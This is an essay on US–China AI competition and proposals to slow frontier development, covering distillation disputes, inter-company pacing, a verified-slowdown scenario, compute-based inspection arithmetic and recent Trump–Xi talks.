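CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* describes a letter against banning open-weight models, signed by more than 20 American companies. The letter also opposes sweeping restrictions on distillation, because every major developer uses the technique, usually on its own models. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls distillation widely accepted, and says American companies accuse China of theft for using it.

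A more basic objection is that nothing obliges the leader to spend the extra months on safety. In September, President Trump said the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He gave that lead, which is within Anthropic's range, as a reason for sharing less with China, and he refused to slow down. One president's remarks don't establish how companies would behave, but they are evidence against the idea that a comfortable leader will naturally slow down.

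Anthropic also writes that the competition has no point at which one side has conclusively won. If so, a leader that loses a few months could make them up later, and a short pause is much less dangerous than the two-month argument implies.

### Pacing among companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* also supported pacing. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but coordination on pace matters more for the two-month argument because it would let a company slow down without falling behind its nearest American rivals.

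Amodei told an interviewer that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down, according to Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge.

ChinaTalk's estimate suggests that American companies could slow down for several months without Chinese cooperation, provided they all took part and began with their current lead. It does not justify an open-ended slowdown, because China would eventually catch up. Chinese developers gain some of their speed from following the leader, so they would slow down too. If they slowed by half as much as the American companies, China would catch up after 14 months of a complete American stop. If American companies continued at half their usual pace, China would move at three-quarters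 of its own and catch up after 28 months.

Chinese commentators distrusted the proposal for a different reason. Amodei combined it with a call for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, so it looked to them like a plan to slow China down. China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at Trivium, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its progress is the problem.

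Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert whom Sputnik quotes from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to do so while it kept going. Anthropic's delay in November is evidence that at least one company would, but Google kept releasing models, so Ma was at least partly right about the others.

Chip controls protect the lead that would let the United States slow down without falling behind, but they also make China less inclined to believe that the slowdown is about safety. If the United States intends to slow down alone, protecting the lead probably matters more. If it wants China to join, it may eventually have to ease some of the controls in return.

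### A verified slowdown

In July 2026, AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario like *AI 2027*, except that it describes what the group recommends rather than what it expects. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down and to check on each other, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies in several countries advance slowly and in the open. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo said the companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work.

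In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo suggests that economic output could still double every year under the plan. He calls it the least bad plan he knows.

The case for it rests on how dangerous the alternative is. In the worked example that Gan borrowed from the group, an 18-month race at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Suppose a deal would reduce that to 25% if it held. A common objection is that the deal might collapse and the race restart with better algorithms and larger stocks of chips, so suppose that a collapse raises the risk to 90%. If half of such deals collapsed, the overall risk would be

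0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 90% = 57.5%.

This is still better than 75%, and the deal would be worth trying unless the chance of collapse were above about 77%. But someone who thinks a full-speed race carries only a 30% risk would reject the deal, because with the other numbers unchanged, it would be worth trying only if its chance of collapse were below about 8%. Most of the disagreement about the plan is therefore about the danger of racing. Semafor reports that people who favour faster AI development have dismissed the plan because they reject its premise that superintelligence is so dangerous.

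Kokotajlo also concedes that his audience may not listen. He told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good.

### What inspectors would have to find

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar deal, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. The coalition would keep track of chips to enforce the limit.

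Large training runs are relatively easy to limit because they need so many chips. Take a limit of 10²⁶ operations, and chips that each sustain 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A secret data centre with 10,000 of them would take

10²⁶ / (10,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 2 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 230 days, to reach the limit. With 100,000 chips it would take 23 days. So inspectors could overlook a few hundred chips, but they would have to account for nearly all the large clusters. The smuggling figures show how hard this is. A fifth of China's computing power comes from chips that the American government was trying to keep out. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, which may help.

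Better algorithms are harder to detect than a data centre, because a few people with a good idea leave much less evidence. If researchers found a way to train the same model with a third of the computing power, the secret run with 10,000 chips would take 77 days. An agreement therefore has to lower its limits over time or restrict some research. Inspectors would also need to know what companies do with the chips they declare, because the same cluster can be used to serve customers, test a model for safety or design its successor.

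The size of the lead determines how quickly they have to find a violation. This table shows how long a follower would need to catch up if it secretly went back to full speed while the leader kept to the agreement. In the last column, both sides have agreed not to use AI help in research, and the follower secretly uses AI that makes it ten times as fast.

| Lead at the start | Both agreed to stop | Both agreed to half speed | Both agreed not to automate research |
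|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 4 months | 7 days |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 24 days |
| 14 months | 14 months | 28 months | 47 days |

With a short lead, a small violation can decide who comes first. In the formula from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, an extra advantage equal to σ, the uncertainty about the technology, adds 23 percentage points to a country's chance of winning if the two countries are level, but only seven if it is already two σ ahead. A close race therefore gives both the leader and its rival more reason to cheat and to suspect each other.

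The plan in *AI 2040* deliberately narrows the leader's advantage. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that the plan lets many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier, and tries to ensure that no state could suddenly use a large cluster to build superintelligence. Sharing the frontier removes the follower's fear that the leader will dominate it. But no side then has a lead to protect it if another cheats, so the plan needs much better inspection than one that preserves a gap. The leader would be wise to test the inspections before giving up its lead.

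### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Trump also told reporters that he was "not looking to open it up", referring to American AI, but a verified slowdown would require that kind of openness.

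An incident channel is useful only if governments use it. Trivium China's discussion suggests that Beijing might respond to a serious incident as it did to COVID-19, by closing itself off instead of explaining what had happened. The United States would have its own reasons to keep quiet if an incident revealed what an unreleased model could do.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The meeting was still friendly. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. China's account of the meeting also included a promise of more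 cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Beijing wants to preserve its relationship with Trump because it needs to stop further export controls. This gives some support to Anthropic's view that pressure on China need not prevent talks about safety. But a government that keeps talking to avoid new controls may still refuse to let inspectors into its data centres.

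Neither the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced afterwards nor the understanding on military decisions limits how fast either country develops AI. In a speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation that could control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that he and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December and that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on training runs to the other.
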